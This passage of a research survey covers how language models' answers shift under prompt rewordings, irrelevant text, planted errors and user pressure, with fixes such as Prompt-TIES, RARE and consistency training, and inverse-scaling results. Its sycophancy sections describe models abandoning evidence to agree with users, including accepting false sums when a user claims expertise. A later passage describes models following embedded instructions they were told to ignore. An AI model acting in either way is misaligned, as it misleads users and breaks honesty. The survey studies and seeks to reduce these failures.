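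*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of change on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the accuracy lost to the most damaging change of each kind, in percentage points. Word-level changes include typing errors, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

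| | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Increasing the number of parameters roughly eightfold reduced the loss from word-level changes by only a quarter in Llama and a fifth in Qwen. Padding harmed the larger Llama model much less than the smaller one, but it harmed the 8B Qwen model more than twice as much as the 4B. Paraphrases did almost no harm except to GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

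Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in right and wrong answers into task difficulty and brittleness:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts

Suppose a model always gets six questions out of ten right, always gets two wrong, and gets the last two right under half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The last two questions each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the other eight have none, so the average over the ten questions is 0.05. Brittleness therefore accounts for 0.05/0.21, or 24%, of the total variance, and the other 76% comes from some questions being harder than others.

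Brittleness made up about half of the variance for most of the open models, large and small, and a smaller share, but still more than a quarter, for the two commercial models. A constant share can hide a real improvement, however. If brittleness makes up half of the variance, the within-question variance is 0.12 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.045 for one with 90% accuracy. The more accurate model changes far fewer answers but gets the same brittleness score. The score is also an upper limit on the effect of the prompt, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate that effect from random variation in the output.

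### Why the results differ

Whether scale helps depends partly on the type of change. On school mathematics, a single misspelling or a passive sentence mostly stops mattering by 70B parameters. Heavier noise still does harm at that size. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B kept falling as Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors to each prompt. The effect of format changes is the hardest to predict from model size, probably because it depends on the tokenizer and on which layouts were in the training data.

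Even for the same models, the choice of metric can reverse the conclusion about whether scale helps. Sadrieh found that individual answers varied several times less in 8B models than in models of about 1B or less. The spread between the best and worst wordings also fell with size in the Llama family, from 0.287 to 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it grew in the Qwen family.

Worst-case metrics also depend on how many prompts researchers try. Qwen3-VL 235B reversed on 14% of recordings when Jeung and colleagues used three paraphrases of each goal and on 21% when they used seven. Such figures can be compared across model sizes within a study, but not across studies.

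High accuracy also leaves less room for results to vary. This may partly explain why *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable. If larger models are steadier mainly because they are more accurate, their advantage should be largest on tasks they have nearly mastered, such as school mathematics, and smallest on tasks they do badly, such as judging robots. The results mostly fit this pattern.

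Sensitivity to these changes also varies by task. In Otmakhova and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's results changed on 1.6% of mathematics problems but on 8.8% of tasks with detailed instructions, where the exact wording is part of the task. At finding names in text, BERT, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned for that purpose, was about as steady as GPT-4o (7.4% compared with 7.5%). Sensitivity to wording that invites the model to agree with the user is a separate problem, and *SyPS* (2026) found that it did not fall steadily with model size either.

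Some contradictions remain unexplained. When inputs contained misspellings, the robustness gap grew with model size in Yang and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5, but word-level losses shrank slightly with size in Romanou and colleagues' tests of Qwen3. The two studies used different tasks and noise, and the models were trained differently. It is also unclear why format sensitivity fell with size in Qwen2.5-VL but rose in Gemma 3.

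### Training on conflicting wordings

The simplest targeted fix is to fine-tune a model on several wordings of each example, but Sadrieh found that the wordings can work against each other. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to adjust each parameter. When Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each wording in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and these conflicts cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

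Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves the conflicts at every training step:

1. It puts the same examples into the model under every available wording and calculates one gradient per wording.
2. Within each gradient, it sets the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining entries and keeps the sign of the total.
4. It averages only the entries that have this sign, and uses the result to update the parameter.

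For example, four wordings might produce changes of +0.5, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.3 to one parameter. The plain average is +0.1. If none of these entries is among the smallest 20%, Prompt-TIES keeps all four and adds them. The total is positive (+0.4), so it averages only the two positive entries, which also gives +0.4. A variant called Prompt-DARE removes a random 20% of the entries instead of the smallest 20% and enlarges the rest to compensate.

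Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. The main measure was the variance of each question's score across wordings, counting only questions the model had solved under at least one wording. On the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, both methods roughly halved this variance compared with the other training methods. The best result for each was about 0.06. The two methods somewhat reduced Llama's accuracy but gave Qwen its highest accuracy.

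However, the worst wordings remained about as bad as before. Sadrieh also examined six questions that Llama 3.2 1B had answered very inconsistently after ordinary mixed training. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those answers was wrong.

The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, which Sadrieh had trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The wordings conflicted just as much there, but Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's updates do not line up well enough to be merged parameter by parameter. The 8B models were still several times steadier than the small ones under every training method, with a variance below 0.03 at best. Moving to a larger model therefore helped more than the targeted fix in this comparison, although the effect of size cannot be fully separated from the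 difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Training on all the wordings shuffled together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, 1.4 to 2.6 points above training on a single wording. A developer who mainly wants accuracy therefore has little reason to use the more complicated method, though shuffling did not make the answers especially consistent.

### Training code models on altered prompts

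*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code-writing models become more robust after training on badly written requests. The researchers used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision. The training set contained 30,087 programming instructions with solutions, and the researchers altered the instructions in nine ways, including typing errors, swapped letters, synonyms, changes of tense and translation into another language and back.

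They fine-tuned each model once on the clean instructions and once on the altered ones, then tested it on 161 Python problems. This separates the effect of the alterations from that of fine-tuning itself. The table gives averages over the six versions, with all nine kinds of alteration mixed together.

| | Original models | Fine-tuned on clean prompts | Fine-tuned on altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
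| Solved with clean prompts | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Solved with altered prompts | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative drop | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the altered examples. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone raised the success rate on altered prompts by 20 points. Altered examples raised it by another half a point but lowered the success rate on clean prompts by one point. The gap between clean and altered prompts narrowed from 4.6 points to 3.1, but two thirds of that narrowing came from the models doing worse on clean prompts.

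The results behind the average vary widely between models. For CodeLlama 7B at full precision, fine-tuning on altered examples raised success on altered prompts from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered it on clean prompts by 2.4 points. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the most robust model before fine-tuning, did worse on both kinds of prompt when fine-tuned with altered examples than with clean ones.

Size alone did little to make the untuned models more robust. StarCoder 3B solved 20.2% of the clean problems, compared with 15.3% for the 1B version, but both solved only about 3% of the altered ones. After fine-tuning on altered prompts, the 1B model solved 17.7% of the altered problems and the 3B model 23.8%. Misreading words probably explains little of the untuned models' failure, because sentence-level changes such as a different tense hurt the 1B model almost as much as typing errors did. The untuned models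 may have needed practice at following instructions.

Liu and colleagues also mixed clean and altered examples in different proportions. Sets with 50–70% altered examples gave the best balance between robustness and accuracy. At 70%, the relative drop for CodeLlama 7B was about 20 points smaller than after fine-tuning on clean examples only, with only a small loss on clean prompts. Beyond 90%, robustness could still improve, but accuracy fell more.

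Liu and colleagues then kept the share of altered examples at 60% and varied the size of the training set. Cutting it to a half or a quarter made the models less accurate and less robust. Doubling it to about 60,000 examples reduced the relative drop by a further 25–35% in four of the six versions, with little change on clean prompts. Tripling it did not improve most models further and slightly lowered the success rate of some, though CodeGen 2B continued to improve. They suggest that the extra examples were increasingly redundant.

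## Irrelevant text, planted errors and pressure from the user

Some changes to a question add content that can mislead a model, whereas misspellings and new layouts leave the content unchanged. The model may fail to ignore irrelevant text, fail to check a step that someone else got wrong, or agree with the user instead of giving the answer it would otherwise give. The wrong answers can look alike, but these failures have different causes, and model size affects them differently.

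### Irrelevant text

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study, tested models on school mathematics problems that contained irrelevant clauses. In a problem of this kind, a farmer might pick 40 apples on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, with five of Tuesday's apples smaller than usual. The farmer has 65 apples, but a model that tries to use every number may subtract the five small ones and answer 60. According to Aravindan and Kejriwal's summary, the study also found that after the variables were renamed or the logic was reordered, models failed on problems they had previously been able to solve.

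In real use, distractors are often much longer, such as search results on the wrong subject or earlier turns of an unrelated conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such text to 2,766 questions from 11 tests covering reasoning, tool use, social bias and other areas. They tried random documents, random chat histories and hard distractors, which look relevant but don't help to answer the question. On most tests the added text averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

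All seven models in the main comparison did worse with distracting text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard distractors. The largest drop was 81%, for an 8B Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. However, these averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

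Lee and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B to isolate the effect of size. Robustness generally rose with size, most clearly between 4B and 8B, but the 14B and 32B models were almost equally robust. The researchers conclude that scale alone gives limited returns. However, 32B is only a little more than double 14B, so this is weak evidence about what a tenfold increase would do. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a slightly larger share of its score to hard distractors than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash (38% compared with 35%).

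Two other Qwen3 models, the 4B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters, had nearly equal scores without distractors, at 58.4 and 58.8. Their scores fell to 45.2 and 49.9 with random documents, and to 32.7 and 35.0 with hard distractors. The larger model was therefore a little more robust than its score without distractors would suggest.

When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor and kept the total length constant, the mixtures did more harm than any single kind, so the length of the added text does not explain the failures. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models generated more reasoning, apparently because they treated the distractor as something to work through. Longer reasoning is therefore not an obvious remedy.

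A test on simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. The problems included a useless sentence, which in one problem about a cat and a dog gave a probability that the animals had certain weights. Lee and colleagues measured attention, which is how strongly a model weights each earlier token as it produces the next one. Qwen3 4B gave far more attention to the useless sentence when it got such problems wrong than when it got them right. This correlation doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors.

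### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues tried to fix this failure with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that found the relevant passage.

The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) method adds a reward for the reasoning itself. The model has to write the useful information between two markers, either copied or paraphrased, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference passage. The training questions come with a helpful hint, a distractor, both or neither. The full dataset has 4.5 million examples, and the smallest version has 4,500.

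The table shows average scores with hard distractors.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 8B (DeepSeek-R1 version) | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Most of the small models' improvement came from the outcome reward. RARE added only about two points to each model, but that was most of the 30B model's gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing earlier skills.

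Training with RARE also raised scores on questions without distractors, so part of the improvement probably comes from better problem-solving. But the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily during training, which suggests that training also improved the filtering of distractors.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the fix beats a larger model. In the table, the untrained 30B model still scores well above the trained 4B model. But in the earlier comparison, the same two models without training were only 2.3 points apart, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why the models' starting scores differ between the two experiments.

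### Errors planted in a worked solution

When misleading text is part of the solution, a model has to correct it, not just ignore it. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives away half. The partly worked solution contained a planted error, 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. It surely could have added 42 and 14, because it solved 98% of the problems when the given steps were correct. With planted arithmetic errors, it solved 73%.

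Gemini 3 Flash labelled a similar error in another problem a typo and recalculated the value. Mistral Large first proposed reviewing the given solution, then reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Robustness here depends on whether a model checks the steps and can do the arithmetic.

The study applied each of five kinds of change to 100 problems. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the models kept on average, and how much the smallest model, Ministral 3B, kept. The last column gives the slopes of the fitted lines in percentage points.

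| Change to the worked solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 80.3% | 27.5% | 19.4 points |
| Changed units | 90.5% | 60.2% | 6.5 points |
| Missing steps | 97.4% | 80.8% | 3.1 points |
| False claim by the problem's author | 96.5% | 91.9% | 2.6 points |
| Superfluous remarks | 99.1% | 93.9% | 0.6 points |

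The slopes differ mainly because small models start from such different levels. At 1 billion parameters, the fitted line for wrong arithmetic is at about 41.5%, which leaves 58.5 points to gain. The lines for missing steps and false claims start at about 91%, which leaves about 9. The averages imply that the line for changed units starts near 77% and the one for superfluous remarks near 98%. Aravindan and Kejriwal instead take the different slopes as evidence that the changes test distinct abilities.

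For all five changes, a tenfold increase in model size removes roughly 30% of the loss the line predicts for a 1B model. Scale therefore reduces the losses from superfluous remarks and wrong arithmetic by about the same proportion, although the reduction in points is 32 times smaller for superfluous remarks.

A straight line also doesn't show that the improvement was among the smaller models. With wrong arithmetic, the three models with about 8 billion parameters kept between 64% and 75% of their accuracy, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters in total, kept 95%. There was no clear trend above that size. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.2, both more than six times as large as Scout, kept 92% and 94%. With 100 problems per test, differences this small could be due to chance.

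The results for changed units should be interpreted more cautiously. The planted step was usually correct but in a different unit, for example 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. Some questions asked how long something would take without specifying a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could be marked wrong. The scoring may therefore explain part of the apparent weakness of large models.

Some developers have tried fine-tuning on corrupted reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal mention this approach but did not test it. They recommend verifying the numbers with an external tool, which would catch a wrong sum whatever the model's size.

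The false claims followed a correct equation and took the form "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 90% to 73%, but most large models were unaffected. Sometimes a claim led to a wrong answer even though the model did not accept it. In a problem about daily squats, Ministral 8B did not accept the false sum, but it reinterpreted the problem and answered 60 instead of 45. Aravindan and Kejriwal call this a test of sycophancy, but the claim is attributed to a third person and the user expresses no opinion, so high scores do not show that a model will disagree with its user.

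### Disagreeing with the user

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the user's view instead of the evidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 770 claims from two official assessments of climate change in the United States. The models had to choose the level of confidence that the assessments gave each claim: very high, high, medium or low. The user then argued for a level at the far end of the scale from the correct one by stating a personal belief, doubting the model's rating or appealing to other researchers.

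The appeal to other researchers often reduced accuracy the most. When the prompt contained no supporting evidence, it cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped only from 31.8% to 28.3% under the same appeal, but fell to 14.7% when the user merely questioned its rating.

Accuracy under pressure did not rise steadily with size in either Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5. When the user appealed to other researchers and the prompt included no evidence, Gemma 3 scored 54.2% at 270M, 0% at 1B and 4B, and 26.9% at 12B. Qwen2.5 scored 0% at 0.5B, 7.4% at 7B and 36% at 32B.

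The smallest Gemma model scored 54.2% with or without pressure, but it was probably not robust, because answering "high" every time would score 53.9%. Without the smallest model, the Gemma results in this condition look more like a failure that starts to lessen at 12B.

Besides applying pressure, each prompt ended with the instruction "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that chose the user's level was also following an instruction. As models grow from 0.27B to 32B parameters, they may get better at following such requests before they get better at weighing them against the evidence. That would produce a dip in the middle of the range, though the study did not test this explanation.

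Adding evidence to the prompt did not always improve accuracy. When the user appealed to other researchers, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 26.9% to 16.6% with the scientific evidence included, and to 11.7% when the prompt also listed gaps in the research. It rose to 47.3% only when the prompt added the authors' explanation of their confidence. Qwen2.5 7B improved with each addition, from 7.4% to 56.5%. Even Qwen2.5 32B reached only 66.5% with all the material, although the authors' explanation often states the level of confidence explicitly.

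*SyPS* measured whether a model's judgement of a social situation changes with the way the user presents it. It gave nine models eight versions of each situation. In one version, for example, the user asks for reassurance, and in another, for an independent judgement. The score is the share of the 28 pairs of versions in which one answer sides with the user and the other does not. A model that sides with the user in two of the eight versions scores 2 × 6 / 28, or 0.43. A model scores zero if it always or never sides with the user, so a low score can also mean constant flattery.

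Models between 7B and 14B varied widely on this score, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest average. It was the only model above 14B, so the apparent benefit of scale rests on one model. The wording had large effects. On a set of statements with unsupported assumptions, asking for reassurance raised the agreement rate by 22 percentage points, and asking for independent judgement lowered it by 20.

### How training can teach agreement

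Developers often train models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *SyPS* cites earlier evidence that people may favour answers that match their own views.

Suppose raters with a false belief choose the answer that agrees with them in 60 of 100 comparisons. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Agreement then gets the better score every time instead of 60% of the time, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

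Sycophancy may come from instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, as well as from human approval. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Google's PaLM models on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. Instruction tuning made the 8B model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. The researchers suggest that the training data had not taught the model to tell an opinion from an instruction.

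Sycophancy also grew with size, even in PaLM models without instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues report an increase of 19.8% from 8B to 62B and another 10% from 62B to 540B. They suggest this may be because larger models are better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. The models showed no preference for those options when the prompt didn't include the opinion.

A user's opinion could also lead models to accept statements they would otherwise reject. Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every instruction-tuned model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to accept it.

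### Synthetic data that separates truth from opinion

Wei and colleagues' fix was to train the models on examples in which the user's opinion gives no clue to the right answer:

1. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment.
2. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random.
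3. They drew 100,000 of these examples, tested each model on the claims without the user's opinion, and removed the ones it got wrong.
4. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps.

The third step matters because a model that cannot tell whether a claim is true cannot learn that the truth is independent of the user. The right answers would appear to agree or disagree with the user at random. The 62B model rejected nearly all of the false sums with this filter, but behaved erratically on them without it.

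On questions without a correct answer, the training reduced agreement with the user by 4.7% to 10%, depending on the model, which is only about a quarter to a half of the increase in agreement from 8B to 62B. On the false sums, the larger models became almost perfectly accurate, even though the training data contained no mathematics. The 8B model got worse and accepted every false sum, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing.

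Wei and colleagues tested only false sums, so a model that had learned to reject everything would also have scored 100%. A model is less likely to have learned this because the training examples included both true and false claims.

### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, removed the need for correct labels. They asked a model a plain multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. They then added a user who suggests a wrong option, for example "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. For each pair of prompts, training minimises

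loss = −log P(answer to the plain question | question with the user's suggestion)

If the model gives its original answer a probability of 0.2 after the suggestion, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.22.

This method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced, works on the model's output. Irpan and colleagues also tried a version that works on the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer. This version penalises the squared distance between the two prompts' activations over the text that both prompts share at the end.

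In a preliminary experiment, Irpan and colleagues copied Gemma 2 2B's activations for a plain question into the model while it processed the same question with a suggested answer added. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The training questions came from three public datasets, and one pass through them was enough. Irpan and colleagues do not report the number of question pairs, but a similar training set against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) had only 830 to 1,330 examples. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. The table shows results before and after training on outputs.

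| | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy without a suggestion | Estimated effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% | 38 → 26 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% | 22 → 13 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% | 27 → 15 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% | 26 → 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% | 11 → 7 points |

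The last column corrects for mistakes the model would make without a suggestion. Gemma 2 2B is right 61% of the time without one, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the user's wrong option 13% of the time anyway. It chose that option 51% of the time when the user suggested it, so the suggestion accounts for about 38 points.

In Gemma 3, a nearly sevenfold increase in size barely changed the effect of a user's wrong suggestion (27 points compared with 26), while the training cut it to 15 points at both sizes. The trained 4B model avoided the user's wrong answer more often than the untrained 27B model (74.0% compared with 67.8%), although it remained much less accurate on ordinary questions. In Gemma 2, scale reduced the effect more than the training did. The effect was 22 points in the untrained 27B model and 26 in the trained 2B model.

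Training on activations worked about as well against sycophancy, but it lowered the ordinary accuracy of Gemma 2 2B and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 2.5 points. It also takes more work, because developers need access to the model's internal calculations.

The source of the target answers mattered more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, the model became more sycophantic, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

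Consistency training can only preserve what a model already does. If the model answers a question wrongly without pressure from the user, it learns to repeat the mistake under pressure. It could also learn to ignore users who are right, and the main sycophancy test would not reveal this because the user's suggestions in that test were always wrong.

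## Tasks on which larger models do worse

Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic as they grew, so a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at doing what its users want. Suppose a user asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and gives the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". In ordinary text, the next word is almost always "fonder". A small model that has barely learned the saying might give "heavy" a probability of 30%, because the word appears in the prompt, and "fonder" 20%. A larger model that gives "fonder" 90% predicts ordinary text much better but gets this question wrong.

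### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions and showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win because of a quirk in one model family. Contractors answered a sample of the questions and agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time on every winning task. This check matters because larger models would score worse than smaller ones on almost any easy test if its answer key were wrong.

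The contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won third prizes of $5,000 and none won a first or second prize. Many of the tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The contest also cannot show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were deliberately looking for examples of it.

McKenzie and colleagues count a model as larger if its training used more computation, whether from more parameters, more data or both. They measure computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and their models took from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs to train.

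### Four causes of inverse scaling

They sorted the winning tasks by likely cause. The table shows one item for each.

| Cause | Item | Right answer | Wrong answer that larger models tend to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | A quotation that must end in "heavy" begins "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| Unwanted imitation | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet. Is this conclusion correct? | Yes | No |
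| Distractor task | A beagle is not a type of what: dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
| Misleading examples | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He played and won. Was that the right decision? | No | Yes |

A strong prior is something the model learned in pretraining that outweighs the prompt. On the quotation task, called Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with scale in most model families, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. In a related task, models had to copy a sentence containing a mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. Post-training on human feedback strengthened this trend in two model families, even though it was meant to make the models follow instructions.

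*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested the same weakness in code by swapping two built-in Python functions. After a program swaps "len", which measures length, with "print", which displays text, it must use "print" to measure length. According to McKenzie and colleagues, larger models were less accurate on such programs.

Unwanted imitation occurs because training text contains people's mistakes. The argument about John's pet is valid, but people often get this form of reasoning wrong. Most model families went from nearly 100% accuracy in small models to nearly 0% in large ones, so the larger models moved towards the human error. However, the small models' scores don't show that they reasoned well, because the right answer to every question in this task was "Yes" and a model could score 100% by always agreeing.

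*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had already provided better evidence of imitation. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks what to take for a viral infection, and a wrong answer is a full course of antibiotics. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning with a different objective to help more than further scaling. McKenzie and colleagues cite later work in which training on human feedback reversed the trend for common misconceptions.

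Imitating training data can also widen the robustness gap while accuracy improves. McKenzie and colleagues describe an evaluation of OpenAI's Codex in which larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even when the prompt contained subtle bugs. But the gap between their results with buggy and clean prompts grew, probably because buggy code in the training data tends to come before more buggy code.

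A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. To answer the question about the beagle, a model has to know that a beagle is a dog and then apply the "not". Small models cannot handle the format, so they guess and are right about half the time. Somewhat larger models know that a beagle is a dog but miss the negation, so they do worse than guessing.

Misleading examples are correct but fit more than one rule. Larger models can do worse on them because they can pick up the wrong rule, while small models pick up neither. The prompt for the betting question includes ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model could learn to judge a bet by its expected value or by its outcome. David's bet has an expected value of 0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50, or −$46.70, so he should not have played. But he won, so a model that judges by the outcome would answer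 that he should have.

In the quotation and beagle items, as in Otmakhova and colleagues' negated mathematics problems, the model ignores words that should change its answer. The betting item is closer to an ordinary robustness failure, because David's luck should not affect the judgement.

### Trends that reverse in still larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six showed U-shaped scaling, in which performance first falls and then rises as models get larger, and performance on the remaining task improved throughout.

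The table shows the ten tasks scored by accuracy. The last two columns give the 540B model's accuracy with one solved example in the prompt, first without and then with the reasoning behind the example's answer.

| | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, one example | 540B, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated questions (beagle) | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
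| Changed quotations | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Valid arguments (John's pet) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% |
| Bets | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| Copying mistakes | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | 72.8% | 32.5% |
| Redefined symbols | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
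| Choosing new information | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 47.5% | 83.4% |
| Breaking a pattern | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Algebra with repeated answers | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | 79.3% | 64.5% |

A failure can persist on a task with a U-shaped trend. The 540B model beat the 1B model on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, betting and rounding. Average accuracy over all ten tasks fell from 52.7% at 1B to 36.5% at 8B, then rose to 40.3% at 62B and 55.9% at 540B. The arguments whose right answer is always the same account for 10 of the 16 points lost between 1B and 8B. Google trained the 1B model on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the drop from 1B to 8B reflects more than parameter count.

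Wei and colleagues suggest that every task contains a distractor task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest ignore it and do the real task. They describe this as speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues likewise thought that tasks with distractors or misleading examples were the most likely to recover with scale, and that those involving strong priors or imitation were harder to predict. In PaLM, both tasks with misleading examples recovered, but only two of the four distractor tasks did, the same share as for strong priors.

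Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. One contest task told models to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs as models learned to copy, then declined as they became better at following the instructions they were supposed to ignore.

Solved examples helped PaLM on most tasks. With an example drawn at random for each question, the four remaining inverse trends became flat or U-shaped. The choice of example mattered, however. On the pattern task, the 540B model scored 24.4% with random examples and 0.2% with the single fixed example in the table. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples on other models and also found improvements on most tasks, but examples made every model worse at rounding.

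Adding step-by-step reasoning to the example in the prompt often helped more than using a larger model. PaLM 8B with reasoning outscored the 540B model with the ordinary prompt on seven of the ten tasks. The 1B model often did worse with reasoning, partly because it had to write out an answer instead of choosing between options. On the copying task, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 0.8%. Somebody also has to write the reasoning examples by hand for each task, so this targeted fix helps only when the developer or user already knows about the failure.

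### Decline during pretraining

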